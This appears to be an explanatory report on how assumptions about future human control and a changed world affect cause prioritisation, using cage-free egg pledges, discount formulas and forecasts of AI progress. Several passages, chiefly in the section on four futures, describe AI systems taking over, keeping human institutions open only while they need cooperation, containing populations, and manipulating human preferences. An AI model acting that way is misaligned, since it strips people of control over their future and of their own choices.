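# How assumptions about future human control affect which causes to prioritise under transformative AI

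## Two assumptions behind every estimate of future benefit

Cause prioritisation means comparing problems, or projects across different problems, by how much good an extra unit of money or work would do. Foundations, charities and individual donors use it to choose between, for instance, malaria nets and campaigns against cages for hens. Nearly all the good they compare lies in the future, so each comparison depends on assumptions about what the future will be like. Advanced artificial intelligence casts doubt on two assumptions that people used to take for granted: that the world will keep working roughly as it does now, and that humans will keep running it.

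McDonald's switch to cage-free eggs shows how much can depend on these assumptions. McDonald's (2024) announced in February 2024 that its US restaurants now bought only cage-free eggs, a goal it had set in 2015 and reached two years early. The company bought almost two billion eggs in the US in 2023, which at roughly 300 eggs per hen is the yearly output of more than six million hens. The campaigning and planning are over, but the benefit recurs every year the arrangement lasts. It will last only as long as McDonald's exists and sells eggs, those eggs come from hens, and someone outside the company would notice and object if the cages came back.

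That last condition matters more than it may seem. Burger King made a similar promise in 2012 and had not kept it in the US when Nation's Restaurant News checked in 2024. Dunkin' and Denny's were also short of their goals. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal charities, tracks such promises. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* reports that the alliance's 2025 count covered 1,147 companies with deadlines of 2024 or earlier. Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, written for The Humane League, reports that the share of promises kept had risen from 89% to 92% in a year. The campaigners did the counting themselves, but the high rate is good evidence that companies keep most of these promises when charities monitor them, brand managers worry about bad publicity and farmers can borrow money to rebuild their barns. It is no evidence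 of what companies would do without those conditions.

### What a donor is trying to measure

A project's counterfactual impact is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If new laws would have forced McDonald's to stop using eggs from caged hens by 2030 anyway, the egg campaign won those hens about six years of better housing rather than a permanent change. Good events can end a project's impact, just as bad ones can. If a cheaper product replaces eggs altogether in 2035, hens will leave the cages with or without McDonald's promise, so the promise will have no counterfactual impact from that year on.

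Marginal cost-effectiveness is the counterfactual impact of the next unit of money or work, divided by what that unit costs. It depends on which opportunities remain as well as on the size of the problem, so a small problem can offer the next donor more than a vast one. For example, the first campaigners against cages could approach the largest buyers in the country, while those who join now mostly pursue the few buyers that have not yet changed.

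Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from a group of Oxford philosophers and economists, uses this common definition. The transition is the period in which such AI changes the world, whether over months or decades. An early intervention is work done before the transition, such as the cage-free campaign or this year's research on controlling AI systems. The term refers only to when the work is done, and the benefits may come months or a thousand years later.

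Someone can accept that transformative AI is coming and still see no reason to change plans. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes this position in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. On this view, AI speeds up science and technology, people do the good and bad things they would have done anyway, and the world reaches the same future sooner. Karnofsky disagrees but thinks the position is a sensible starting point, because anyone who wants to prepare for AI must then say what it would change apart from the speed. Even on this view, a donor has reason to adjust for the faster pace, since if fifty years of ordinary change fit into five, a promise that would have stayed relevant for thirty years stays relevant for three.

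### Four futures

A recognisable future is one whose companies, laws, markets and habits are close enough to today's that current methods of doing good still work. A transformed future is so changed that nobody can assume those methods work, whoever is in charge. The distinction depends on whether the methods work, and much less on how the world looks. For an egg campaigner, a world with fusion power and household robots is recognisable if supermarkets still buy eggs and still dislike bad publicity. A world can also have familiar streets and be transformed, if no firm in it depends on customers any more.

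Human control is a separate matter. Humans have control when some of them, whether many or few, still make the decisions that determine how the future goes. Those people need not be wise or kind. Humans can hand an enormous amount of work to machines and keep control, provided they can take the decisions back. Loss of control means that humans no longer determine the outcome, either because AI systems take over or because people gradually stop mattering to how things are run. Karnofsky describes a takeover as AI systems with goals of their own displacing humans as "the species that determines how things will play out".

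One of these assumptions could easily hold while the other fails. Humans could stay firmly in charge of a world with no farms, no wages and billions of digital minds (software that has experiences of its own, if such a thing is possible). It is doubtful that an egg campaigner's skills would be useful in that world.

The two assumptions give four combinations, but two of them are not useful as they stand. A recognisable world outside human control is too unstable to plan around, for reasons explained below. A transformed world under human control covers such different cases that it needs to be split by how many humans have a say.

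| Future | Do today's methods work? | Who settles how things go? | What becomes of the egg promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable | Yes | Humans, through institutions much like today's | It holds while campaigners keep watch |
| Transformed, broad human control | Unknown | Large numbers of humans, perhaps through new institutions | It lapses unless people write its purpose into new rules |
| Transformed, small group in control | Unknown | A government, a company or a handful of individuals | It depends on what the group wants |
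| Loss of control | Unknown | AI systems, or processes that no human can redirect | It depends on whether hens exist and how AI systems treat them |

Karnofsky gives a reason to take control by a small group seriously. If AI can fit the equivalent of hundreds of years of scientific progress into a few months, then a country or coalition that gets there a few months before its rivals in effect has technology hundreds of years ahead of theirs. Karnofsky compares this to the few smallish European states that once took over much of the world. The Global Priorities Institute also lists AI-enabled dictatorship as a separate catastrophe from human disempowerment and human extinction. (This report counts extinction caused by AI as loss of control.) The number of people in charge matters to a donor because ten years spent changing public attitudes to animals could achieve a great deal if the public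 still decides, but almost nothing if eleven people decide and the campaign influenced none of them. The boundary between small-group and broader control is a matter of degree, and many real governments would be hard to classify.

The missing combination, a recognisable world that humans do not control, could exist for a while. AI systems working towards a takeover would have reason to leave shops and courts open for as long as they needed human cooperation. Under gradual displacement, where people give up one decision after another, daily life might look normal for years after people could no longer change course. But companies, laws and markets keep their present shape because people work in them, buy from them, vote on them and sue over them. Once human choices no longer decide anything, those institutions survive only as long as AI systems find them useful or harmless.

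AI systems could conceivably preserve the old institutions on purpose. Karnofsky leaves open whether AI systems that defeated humanity would kill people or only contain them, and a contained population might keep its shops and parliaments. But its laws would bind nobody outside the contained area, and campaigners could no longer affect anything beyond it. So human institutions would survive the loss of human control for a passing stage at most, unless the AI had rather particular preferences. For projects that deliver their benefits during that stage, the loss of control makes no difference yet. A hen that leaves her cage in those years gains as much as she would have under human rule, so an estimate can count those years together with the ordinary ones before them.

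### The basic formula

The four futures allow a compact statement of what a project is worth:

V = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄, or V = Σ pᵢvᵢ

V is the expected value of the project. The subscript i labels the four futures in the order of the table, and Σ means summing over all of them. The probability that future i comes about is pᵢ. The project's counterfactual value in that future is vᵢ = Wᵢ − Uᵢ, where Wᵢ is how good future i is with the project and Uᵢ is how good the same future is without the project. The unit of value can be anything that allows comparison, such as years of healthy life. Dividing V by the cost of the project gives its cost-effectiveness.

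The four futures must not overlap, because their probabilities have to sum to one. Each future is therefore a course of events over the whole period in which the project could do any good. If each described the world at a single moment, they would overlap, since a world that ends in loss of control starts out as the present one. A future counts as recognisable only if it stays recognisable throughout the period, and v₂, v₃ and v₄ include whatever the project achieves in the ordinary years before the transition.

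An estimate that never mentions AI is the special case in which p₁ equals one and the other three probabilities are zero. Few people who make such estimates would defend those numbers, even though their calculations depend on them. A project can also backfire in some futures, making vᵢ negative, and for many projects nobody knows even the sign of v₂, v₃ or v₄.

In this form the formula takes the probabilities as given. That suits an egg campaign, which makes an AI takeover neither more nor less likely. It does not suit work whose whole purpose is to prevent one. If a project moves the probability of future i from pᵢ to qᵢ, its value becomes

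V = Σ pᵢvᵢ + Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)Wᵢ

The left-hand sum is the same as before and counts improvements within each future. The right-hand sum counts the gain from making better futures more likely. The new probabilities also sum to one, so making one future more likely makes another less likely, and the gain depends on the difference in value between them. Someone who thought that humans and AI systems would run the world equally well would see no point in spending money to keep humans in charge. Assumptions about control therefore affect the estimate through both what a project can do in each future and how valuable each future is.

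### Before and after the transition

Advisers to animal charities have proposed a division by time that fits within this scheme. They separate a "normal(ish)" era, which one can picture as the present with some foreseeable changes, from a transformed era in which AI has upended almost everything. The four futures are alternatives to one another, but a single future can include both eras. A recognisable future has only the normal era, while the other three have both.

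Each vᵢ then splits into nᵢ + tᵢ, where nᵢ is the benefit that arrives in the normal era and tᵢ the benefit that arrives in the transformed one. In the recognisable future t₁ is zero, because the transformed era never comes. The egg promise has a substantial n, which shrinks if the transition comes early. To claim a large t for it, an advocate would need to explain specifically how a restaurant chain's purchasing policy would keep affecting animals once restaurants, farms and perhaps money work differently. A project has to deliver its benefits before the transition if it aims at n, or have effects that survive the transition if it aims at t.

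Dividing the future into two eras is a simplification. Upheaval may come gradually, or reach software firms years before it reaches poultry farmers, so the normal era may end at different times for different causes. The division is still useful because advocates for a cause have to say which era its benefits fall in.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

The normal era may end soon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the time horizon was about one hour. By November 2026 the newest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's latest results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,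 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which published those results, estimates that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year. McDonald's took more than eight years to stop using eggs from caged hens after deciding to do so, and anyone who funds a similar campaign today is relying on a guess about what the world will be like after a similar wait.

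A blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling every 3.6 months, an error of that size changes the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

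*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a deeper objection. It compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff hand to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons on everyday work were growing as fast as those on the benchmark, a fortyfold gap would amount to a delay of about nineteen months, which would make little difference to a charity with a ten-year plan. Naam argues that horizons on everyday work are growing more slowly and that the gap is widening. If so, the normal era could last much longer, and projects whose benefits arrive slowly deserve more credit.

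Some of the evidence that would help settle this is not public, so donors outside the AI companies have to choose their probabilities without it. METR also examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

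The debate involves several groups that previously had little reason to talk to each other. Grantmakers have to divide one budget among causes that take very different lengths of time to produce benefits. Global health charities run some programmes that save lives within a year or two and others, such as schooling, that raise incomes decades later. AI researchers supply most of the forecasts, but the Global Priorities Institute points out that even an accurate account of the danger from AI does not show that reducing it should come first, since that depends on how this work compares with other causes. Animal advocates have perhaps had the liveliest dispute. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, which began as an impromptu talk, was meant to alert the movement. Some advocates who took the warning seriously expect fast-food chains and their purchasing policies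 to survive the arrival of even very capable AI, while others think that a world with such AI would have no farms left to reform.

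## Would a world with transformative AI still be recognisable?

In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, Dickens (2026) argues that either AI progress slows down, because it hits a natural limit or because people choose to stop it, or superintelligent AI (AI far better than humans at almost everything) makes the world radically strange. Dickens finds it implausible that very capable AI could arrive while shops, laws and lobbies carry on much as before, which is what an advocate assumes when they expect a fast-food chain's egg policy to outlast that arrival. Dickens also sees no plausible future in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming continues.

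In replies to readers, Dickens narrowed the criticism to advocates who predict that AI will revolutionise technology but change nothing else. Advocates who expect AI to arrive late, or who find it too unpredictable to plan around, can reasonably carry on with ordinary welfare campaigns. Dickens's main example of the mistake concerns cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Many advocates expect advanced AI to solve the technical problems while regulation still holds the product back. One analysis that Dickens quotes even suggests that the farm lobby might fight harder as the product improved.

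### From faster research to different institutions

To illustrate how fast the world could change, Dickens borrows a thought experiment from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Someone lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time a hundred times more slowly than everyone else, so five centuries feel like five years. In the first year, the state changes religion several times and daily life stays the same. The fourth year brings railways, the telegraph, electric light and aeroplanes. People living alongside AI systems that think a hundred times faster than humans would be in a similar position.

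Dickens reasons that another five hundred years of science would at least produce self-copying machines and molecular-scale manufacturing, since both are possible in theory. If AI sped up research a hundredfold, that would take about five years. It could take longer, because some research steps must happen in sequence, or less time, because the AI would be cleverer as well as faster. A civilisation with self-copying machines could easily grow meat more cheaply than any farm.

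If AI only sped up research, the world could still match the advocates' picture of faster laboratories and unchanged parliaments. But Dickens argues that AI would also be general. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any thinking work a person can do, so it would be better than people at campaigning, policy analysis and strategy as well as at biochemistry. Dickens expects close to 100% unemployment, and probably the end of the present political and economic order, even if AI never surpasses a human at the 99th percentile of intelligence. Anyone who counts on AGI to perfect cultivated meat is therefore also assuming a technology that would transform lobbying and legislatures.

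The analysis of cultivated meat acknowledges that AGI might reshape institutions, but says it sticks to existing ones because they allow actionable conclusions. Dickens replies that assuming no change is still a prediction, and that an analysis in need of a simple scenario could instead assume that the first superintelligence becomes a world government and follows the written constitution its makers gave it. Dickens thinks this is unlikely, but more likely than institutions staying the same.

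The argument is strongest against people who treat AI as a research machine, and weaker as a forecast of who wins a political fight. An AI that lobbies better than any human could work for meat companies as well as for their opponents, and the ban on cultivated meat might survive with its help, although the farm lobby would lose one of its better arguments if there were no farm jobs left to defend. Dickens's claim also does not depend on humans losing control. Dickens writes that AGI would shape the future even under human rule, because the humans in charge would rely on it for most of the work.

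The commenter titotal objected that Dickens assumes AI will soon deliver every technology anyone has proposed. Someone from 1965 would struggle to understand a future with immensely powerful pocket computers in which people have travelled no further than the Moon. Dickens accepts unpredictability as a reason to leave AI out of one's plans. But unpredictability counts equally against the advocates, since someone who cannot tell which technical problems AI will solve cannot justifiably predict that it will solve those of cultivated meat.

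### Six scenarios for 2050

The same dispute arose a year earlier over one company's promise. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Vaintrob and West (2025) proposed the division into a normal and a transformed era. They advised charities to give almost no credit for benefits in the transformed era unless there was a specific reason to expect them. They were unsure when that era would begin. They saw a decent chance that the world of 2030 would differ more from today's than today's does from the world of 1800, and some chance that the world of 2050 would be no stranger to us than that of 1990.

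Lewis Bollard, who then ran the farm animal welfare programme at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked in a comment why later benefits should count for almost nothing. He listed six ways the world might look in 2050 and asked whether McDonald's cage-free policy would still matter in each. Michael Dickens replied with rough probabilities.

| The world in 2050 | Does the policy still matter, according to Bollard? | Dickens's probability |
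|---|---|---|
| No physical humans remain, because all are uploaded minds or something worse has happened | No | About 65% |
| Humans remain, but food is completely different | No | About 15% |
| Radical change; people eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's, or cannot afford it | No | Low |
| Radical change, but McDonald's survives, perhaps without staff | Yes | Low |
| AGI matters about as much as the internet did | Yes | Close to zero |
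| No AGI | Yes | About 15% |

Bollard did not think the three worlds where the policy is irrelevant were obviously more likely than the three where it endures. If we treat that as even odds, the policy has a 50% chance of still mattering. Dickens's figures leave about 5% for the scenarios marked "low", which puts the chance between 15% and 20%. Using Dickens's numbers instead of even odds would reduce an estimate of the policy's effect on hens in 2050 to about a third, which is a large cut but leaves the estimate well above zero.

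Much of the gap between Dickens's and Bollard's estimates concerns whether people survive. Dickens's 65% combines a 50% chance that everyone dies with a 15% chance of mind uploading or something like it. On Dickens's numbers, the egg policy still matters in 30% to 40% of the futures in which people survive, which is not far from Bollard's even odds. The list also puts extinction and uploading in one scenario, although uploaded people might be firmly in control of their world. Someone who thinks humans will probably keep control, but otherwise agrees with Dickens, should be much less dismissive of the egg policy than Dickens's headline figure suggests.

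The sharpest exchange was about whether McDonald's would keep its egg policy if it survived in a world where everything else had changed. Bollard saw no clear reason why the company would drop the policy after firing all its staff. Ben West, one of the two reviewers, answered that a McDonald's without human workers already implies a very strange world. West wrote that a rise of about 40% in egg prices gives companies enough cover to abandon their pledges, and that "the new corporate management is robots" would be an even better excuse. Companies' good record on such pledges suggests that high prices have led fewer of them to break their word than this implies. West's other point is harder to answer. In a world where restaurants can run without people, producers would probably soon find something more profitable than battery cages, and possibly crueller, so a promise about cages would no longer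 protect any hens. West was tentative about all this and claimed only that nobody should assume the policy will keep its value by default.

Michael St Jules, another commenter, suggested that automation might make customers so rich that they stop noticing the price difference between caged and cage-free eggs, or happily accept laws against cages. Companies would then have switched anyway, so the campaign could deserve no credit for the policy even if it were still in force in 2050.

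In a short comment on the thread, Mjreard pointed out that if the world stays familiar, the case for special projects on AI and animals is weaker, but conventional campaigns remain as valuable as they were. In another, zdgroff noted that the radical scenarios might arrive much later than many people expect, and estimated a chance of over 50% that AGI either takes more than ten years to have its impact or turns out less radical.

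### Whether people would still want the same things

Dickens doubted that McDonald's could survive because nothing like it existed a thousand years ago, and a decade of AI progress might bring as much change as the past thousand years. St Jules replied that the population turns over many times in a thousand years but not in a decade. On this view, values shift mainly because older generations die and younger ones grow up with different ideas. Ten years after transformative AI arrives, most people alive would have grown up with McDonald's. If AI also extended human life, old habits might last far longer.

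This seems right about people but less decisive about farms. Someone who wants a cheap, familiar breakfast may not care what produced the egg. Farming is more likely to survive if people value how their food is made, and a reader called Hazo argued in a comment on Dickens's essay that many do. Shoppers already pay for outdoor access and for meat without added hormones, and many find cultivated meat disgusting. If humans want meat from real animals, an AGI that does what humans want may well supply it.

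The economics of AGI raises a difficulty for both St Jules and Hazo. Economists usually treat people's preferences as fairly stable, but Kulveit (2026), in *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, doubts that they would stay stable among much more capable minds. Kulveit suggests that adults might be to AI systems as a five-year-old is to her parents. They can usually change what she wants, sometimes by pressure or manipulation but often just by pointing out consequences or letting her try something new. Laws could shield human minds from some kinds of influence, Kulveit suggests, much as they shield children. Without such laws, the fact that the same people are still alive in 2040 is weaker evidence about what they will want.

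### The case for a slow and uneven transition

Dickens's pair of futures resembles a forecast that failed. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that by the end of the century, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single government would rule the world and own all its major weapons. Instead, several rival states kept nuclear weapons for decades without using them on each other. Conventional armies, diplomacy and treaties, including those that predated the bomb, continued to matter.

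The comparison is limited because a bomb can destroy an institution but cannot replace the people who make it work, as AI could. There is also a selection effect, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Russell's failed prediction is therefore weak evidence that AI is safe, and better evidence that an intelligent person can list extreme outcomes and overlook the messier one that happens.

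In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for expecting gradual change. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so AI could be as transformative as the industrial revolution and still be normal in their sense. England had a parliament, a common law and an established church both before and after industrialisation, even though factories greatly changed its towns.

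In a later essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will set the speed at which society is transformed. For example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues treat that delay as a problem to work on, asking whether computer simulation could do part of the testing and how regulators might redesign their procedures.

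Dickens's essay hardly discusses this middle ground. The advocates it criticises imagine new technology under old laws, while Kapoor and colleagues expect the laws to change too, at the speed of legislatures and professions. Such a world could eventually become as strange as anything Dickens describes, but still stay recognisable for twenty years before then. Cheap cultivated meat, for instance, would need factories as well as a recipe. Investors made rich by AI could pay for many factories at once, which might cut the wait to a couple of years, but more factories would not persuade customers who find the product disgusting.

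Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, reject the choice between utopia and doom for a different reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that the "singularity", the moment when technology is supposed to transform the human condition, began with the Industrial Revolution. That transformation has been far messier than anyone could have known, and they expect AI to continue it. They complain that stories of all-powerful AI are "not nearly weird enough" because they leave out how imperfect machines collide with complicated societies. This gives donors little reassurance, since today's methods may fail as thoroughly in a messy future as in a superintelligent one.

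AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, on which Dickens relies, replies that calculations about what AI cannot do will soon be out of date. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, in a loop that ends with far more capable systems. In medicine, a system that could predict a drug's effects in the body accurately enough would remove much of the scientific reason for long trials. The legal requirement for those trials would remain until someone with authority changed it, and how long that took would depend on who controlled the decision.

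Progress could also be uneven. The commenter Hodz imagined AI that replaces every programmer and assists every mathematician but never manages investigative journalism, laboratory work or personal care. Dickens answered that this combination could not last, because skill at coding and mathematics speeds up AI research, which would soon give AI the missing abilities. That reply depends on AI research resembling the tasks AI already does well. Kapoor and colleagues report a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. This weakens Dickens's answer for now, though one better generation of models could overturn the result.

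### Would property rights last?

A corporate pledge depends on the corporation continuing to exist and on other people respecting its ownership. Most economic models assume that property rights are well enforced. Kulveit points out that owning something often means having an entry in a database kept by a state or company. That entry counts only while a state can monitor what people do, has the force to back the claim and is willing to use it. Colonial, communist and despotic governments have shown how quickly property can change hands when power does, even without AI. The company itself may not last either. Firms exist because giving orders inside an organisation is sometimes cheaper than making deals outside it, and AI could make both so cheap that the boundaries between firms become hard to identify.

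Kulveit points out that if an analysis relies on ten crucial assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being true, the whole analysis has only a 0.6% chance of holding (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). This calculation treats the assumptions as independent, but they would not be, because a world that keeps its states is also more likely to keep its courts, land registers and companies. One reader also complained that Kulveit gave no clear example of a model whose conclusions fail, and noted that forecasts of explosive growth or a falling workers' share of income do not obviously depend on human tastes staying fixed.

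*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calls the popular idea that money will stop mattering "most likely completely incorrect". It argues that wealth and physical capital, such as factories and data centres, will matter more and people less if machines replace human labour. Those who already hold power would become more effective and harder to dislodge, while society would have less incentive to look after everyone else. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways to share the gains but set aside how the state would raise the taxes, so they assume that it still can. Kulveit accepts such narrow models, provided that their authors state clearly where the models stop applying.

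The two sides disagree mostly about who would enforce property rights. If today's governments keep control of the use of force, owners may well become more secure. A small group that controlled the most powerful AI would have less reason to respect other people's property, and AI systems that had taken over might have none. The discussion of *On owning galaxies* includes a blunt version of this worry, in which the head of an AI company needs to buy off a few useful allies and can ignore all other property owners.

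However, secure property would not make the future recognisable. McDonald's shareholders might keep all their shares in a world without wages, where most people live on a government allowance or have no income. If the company then earned its money from machines instead of people, its shares would be worth a fortune, and losing an angry customer would barely affect its revenue.

### Evidence that would separate the views

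*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) offers part of a test for deciding between two views of AI's future. Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists who see AI as a normal technology, wrote it with forecasters from the AI Futures Project, who expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build "strong AGI" in a laboratory alone. They think it would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the pace of development. The Asterisk article accepts that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or lost its usefulness. If the world in 2035 looks much as it did in 2025, that would count just as heavily against the forecasters' view.

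Donors who cannot wait until 2035 can watch for earlier signs. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research as models improve. If expert reviewers began to accept the papers, Dickens's claim that AI's remaining gaps will close quickly would look much more plausible. The time between a drug's discovery and its approval would show whether institutions are speeding up along with the science. For the egg policy, the most telling case would be the first large food company to hand its purchasing to AI, because outsiders could check whether it kept the promises its human managers had made.

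Donors who wrongly expect continuity will pay for decades of benefits that never arrive, while those who wrongly expect upheaval will leave hens in cages that a campaign could have emptied, and may let experienced campaigners move to other work. James Özden, commenting on Dickens, suggested that these risks are unequal, because if the future is so strange that nothing advocates do now would predictably help animals in it, most of their counterfactual impact lies in less strange futures, even if those are unlikely.

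In the basic formula, v₂, v₃ and v₄ are then close to zero, apart from benefits that arrive before the transition. If two slow projects pay off only in a recognisable future, p₁ scales both values equally and cannot change which is better. But p₁ does matter when comparing a slow project with one that delivers within two years, or with one that aims to influence the transition itself. Dickens believes that projects of this last kind exist and tentatively favours campaigning for a pause in AI development. Özden supports some of that work but doubts that research can find many actions worth recommending for a world so hard to foresee.

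## Discounting work for the chance that the world changes first

Using the single probability p₁ assumes that the future is either recognisable or not, which is too crude for a project that does a little good every year. If upheaval comes in 2036, a cage-free commitment that takes effect today still gives hens nearly a decade of better housing. A donor therefore needs to estimate the probability that the world is still recognisable in each year the project would bring benefits.

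The simplest way to get one is to choose an obsolescence rate, h. This is the yearly probability that the world changes so much that a project's remaining benefits stop. The chance of getting through one year without such a change is 1 − h. If the rate stays constant, the chance of getting through two years is (1 − h)², and the chance of getting through t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. Multiplying each year's benefit by the chance of reaching that year, and adding up the results, gives

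V = Σ bₜ(1 − h)ᵗ

where bₜ is the benefit due in year t. Economists discount future money with much the same formula, but the reason here is different. A hen's comfort in 2040 matters as much as her comfort in 2027, and is only less likely to come about.

In a hypothetical example, programme A produces equal benefits in each of years 1 to 3, and programme B produces equal benefits in each of years 10 to 49.

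| Obsolescence rate | Share of value A keeps | Share of value B keeps | How many times A's total B must promise to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 43% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 81% | 9% | 9.5 |
| 25% | 58% | 0.6% | 103 |

If the chance of the world changing beyond recognition is 3% a year, the world has a 50% chance of staying recognisable for about 23 years. At 10% a year that period falls to about seven years, and at 25% to less than two and a half. Raising the rate from 3% to 10% reduces the value of programme A by about a seventh and that of programme B by about four fifths. Someone who does not know which of these two rates is closer to the truth cannot tell whether B has to be twice as good as A or nine times as good to be the better choice.

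The discount rate can vary over time. A donor who expects the transition in the early 2030s would use a low rate until then and a higher one afterwards, and would multiply together each year's chance that the world does not change.

### What the rate combines

A single h combines events that have little in common. The beneficiaries may die. The problem may disappear without the project's help, as it would for hens if people stopped eating eggs. Or the problem may remain but the method may stop working, perhaps because companies no longer fear bad publicity. If these events are independent and have yearly probabilities of 1%, 4% and 5%, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 90%, so h is a little under 10%.

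That combined rate suits an egg promise, which any of the events would end, but not a mosquito net that has already saved a child's life. The child goes on living whether or not nets still work in 2040 or malaria has been eradicated by then, so only the 1% annual risk of death from the upheaval matters. Over sixty further years of life, a 1% rate preserves about 75% of the benefit. The combined rate would preserve about 15%, making saving the child look about a fifth as valuable as it is.

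The events also call for different responses. If the main danger to a project is that the problem will be solved without it, the donor can reasonably spend the money elsewhere. If the main danger is that campaigning will stop working, the hens would still be in cages and someone would need to find a new method, which is a reason to keep some money and experienced people available. If everyone may die, preventing that competes for the same money.

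The formula also estimates only the basic formula's n, a project's benefit in the normal era, and sets t, its benefit in the transformed era, to zero. That is about right for a restaurant's egg policy if the transformed world has no restaurants. But it is badly wrong for saving a child from malaria if the child lives to receive medicines that AI discovered, because the change could make the original rescue worth more. Other projects whose effects outlast the transition also need a separate estimate of t.

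### How long a Polish egg promise stays relevant

Anima International, an animal charity, has campaigned for Polish companies to pledge to stop using eggs from caged hens. *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland*, a report by Šimčikas that the charity commissioned, uses three curves to estimate how long those pledges will matter. The first shows how many of a company's hens will be cage-free if it keeps its pledge, and falls slowly as firms merge, forget or cut costs. The second shows how many would have been cage-free if nobody had campaigned professionally in Poland, and rises mainly because the European Union may ban cages. The third shows the chance that the pledge is still relevant, given the possibility of catastrophes, cultured meat or animals bred not to suffer.

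Subtracting the second curve from the first, multiplying the difference by the third and adding up the years gives 26 years of impact. This method separates factors that a single h would combine. It also prevents double counting, since a donor who has already allowed for an EU ban in the second curve should not also raise the obsolescence rate for it.

For the third curve, Šimčikas assumed a 1.5% yearly chance of irrelevance until 2049, 2.5% from 2050 to 2150 and 1% after that. With those rates, the median is 37 years. The rates are based partly on intuition and partly on a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that people will slaughter about as many chickens in 2052 as today, but only 12% as many in 2122. Šimčikas lowered the 2122 figure slightly to allow for human extinction, using a separate forecast of a 1% chance of extinction before 2100, but later acknowledged that a larger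 allowance for such risks would have been reasonable.

The reviewers who divided the future into a normal and a transformed era thought the curve made far too little allowance for AI, so they redrew it with a median of nine years instead of 37. They called their version oversimplified and did not strongly endorse it, but they felt fairly sure that some such discount was worth making, even one as simple as 10% a year. A constant 10% would put the median just under seven years, while a nine-year median implies an average of about 7.4% a year up to that point.

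Cutting the median to a quarter reduces the campaign's estimated value by only roughly half. Šimčikas reports that people's guesses put the deadline for an EU ban at around 2055. If a promise therefore makes its full difference for thirty years and none after that, it is worth about 24 years of full effect with the original rates and about 11 with a constant 7.4%. The estimate doesn't fall further because the expected ban had already removed most of the distant benefits that the steeper curve would take away.

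Halving one estimate could still change the charity's priorities. Šimčikas expects future cage-free work to improve 62 years of animal life per dollar, against 55 for a campaign that helps local residents block new chicken and pig farms. Most of the delays credited to the farm-blocking campaign last a year or less, so the discount would remove a smaller share of its value and would probably put it ahead of cage-free work. But those delays are guesses about how quickly another farm, perhaps in another country, would replace the blocked one, and Šimčikas calls them the weakest part of the model.

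Vasco Grilo, who reviewed the work, pointed out that the relevance curve is not strictly a probability. Human extinction would end the promise's effect all at once, but alternative proteins might take over gradually. If they halved the number of hens, the promise would still help the rest. A curve that falls to 50% can represent either case on average, but a donor who reads it as a 50% chance that the promise still has any effect will misunderstand what is likely to happen.

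Evaluators disagreed widely about how long a campaign's impact would last, even without an allowance for AI. Šimčikas calculates that Ambitious Impact, which helps to start new charities, assumed 8.8 years of impact for cage-free campaigns in the Middle East. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends existing charities, assumed the equivalent of 14.3 years for a campaign in Turkey. The gap between 8.8 and 26 years is larger than the effect of redrawing the Polish curve. Some of it may reflect real differences between countries, although Šimčikas would have chosen much longer periods in both cases.

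### A ten-year limit and its effect on shrimp

The same reviewers offered an even simpler rule that assigns no value to work that takes more than ten years to produce benefits. They called it viable but very simplistic, and suggested that a commissioned forecast could provide a better rate.

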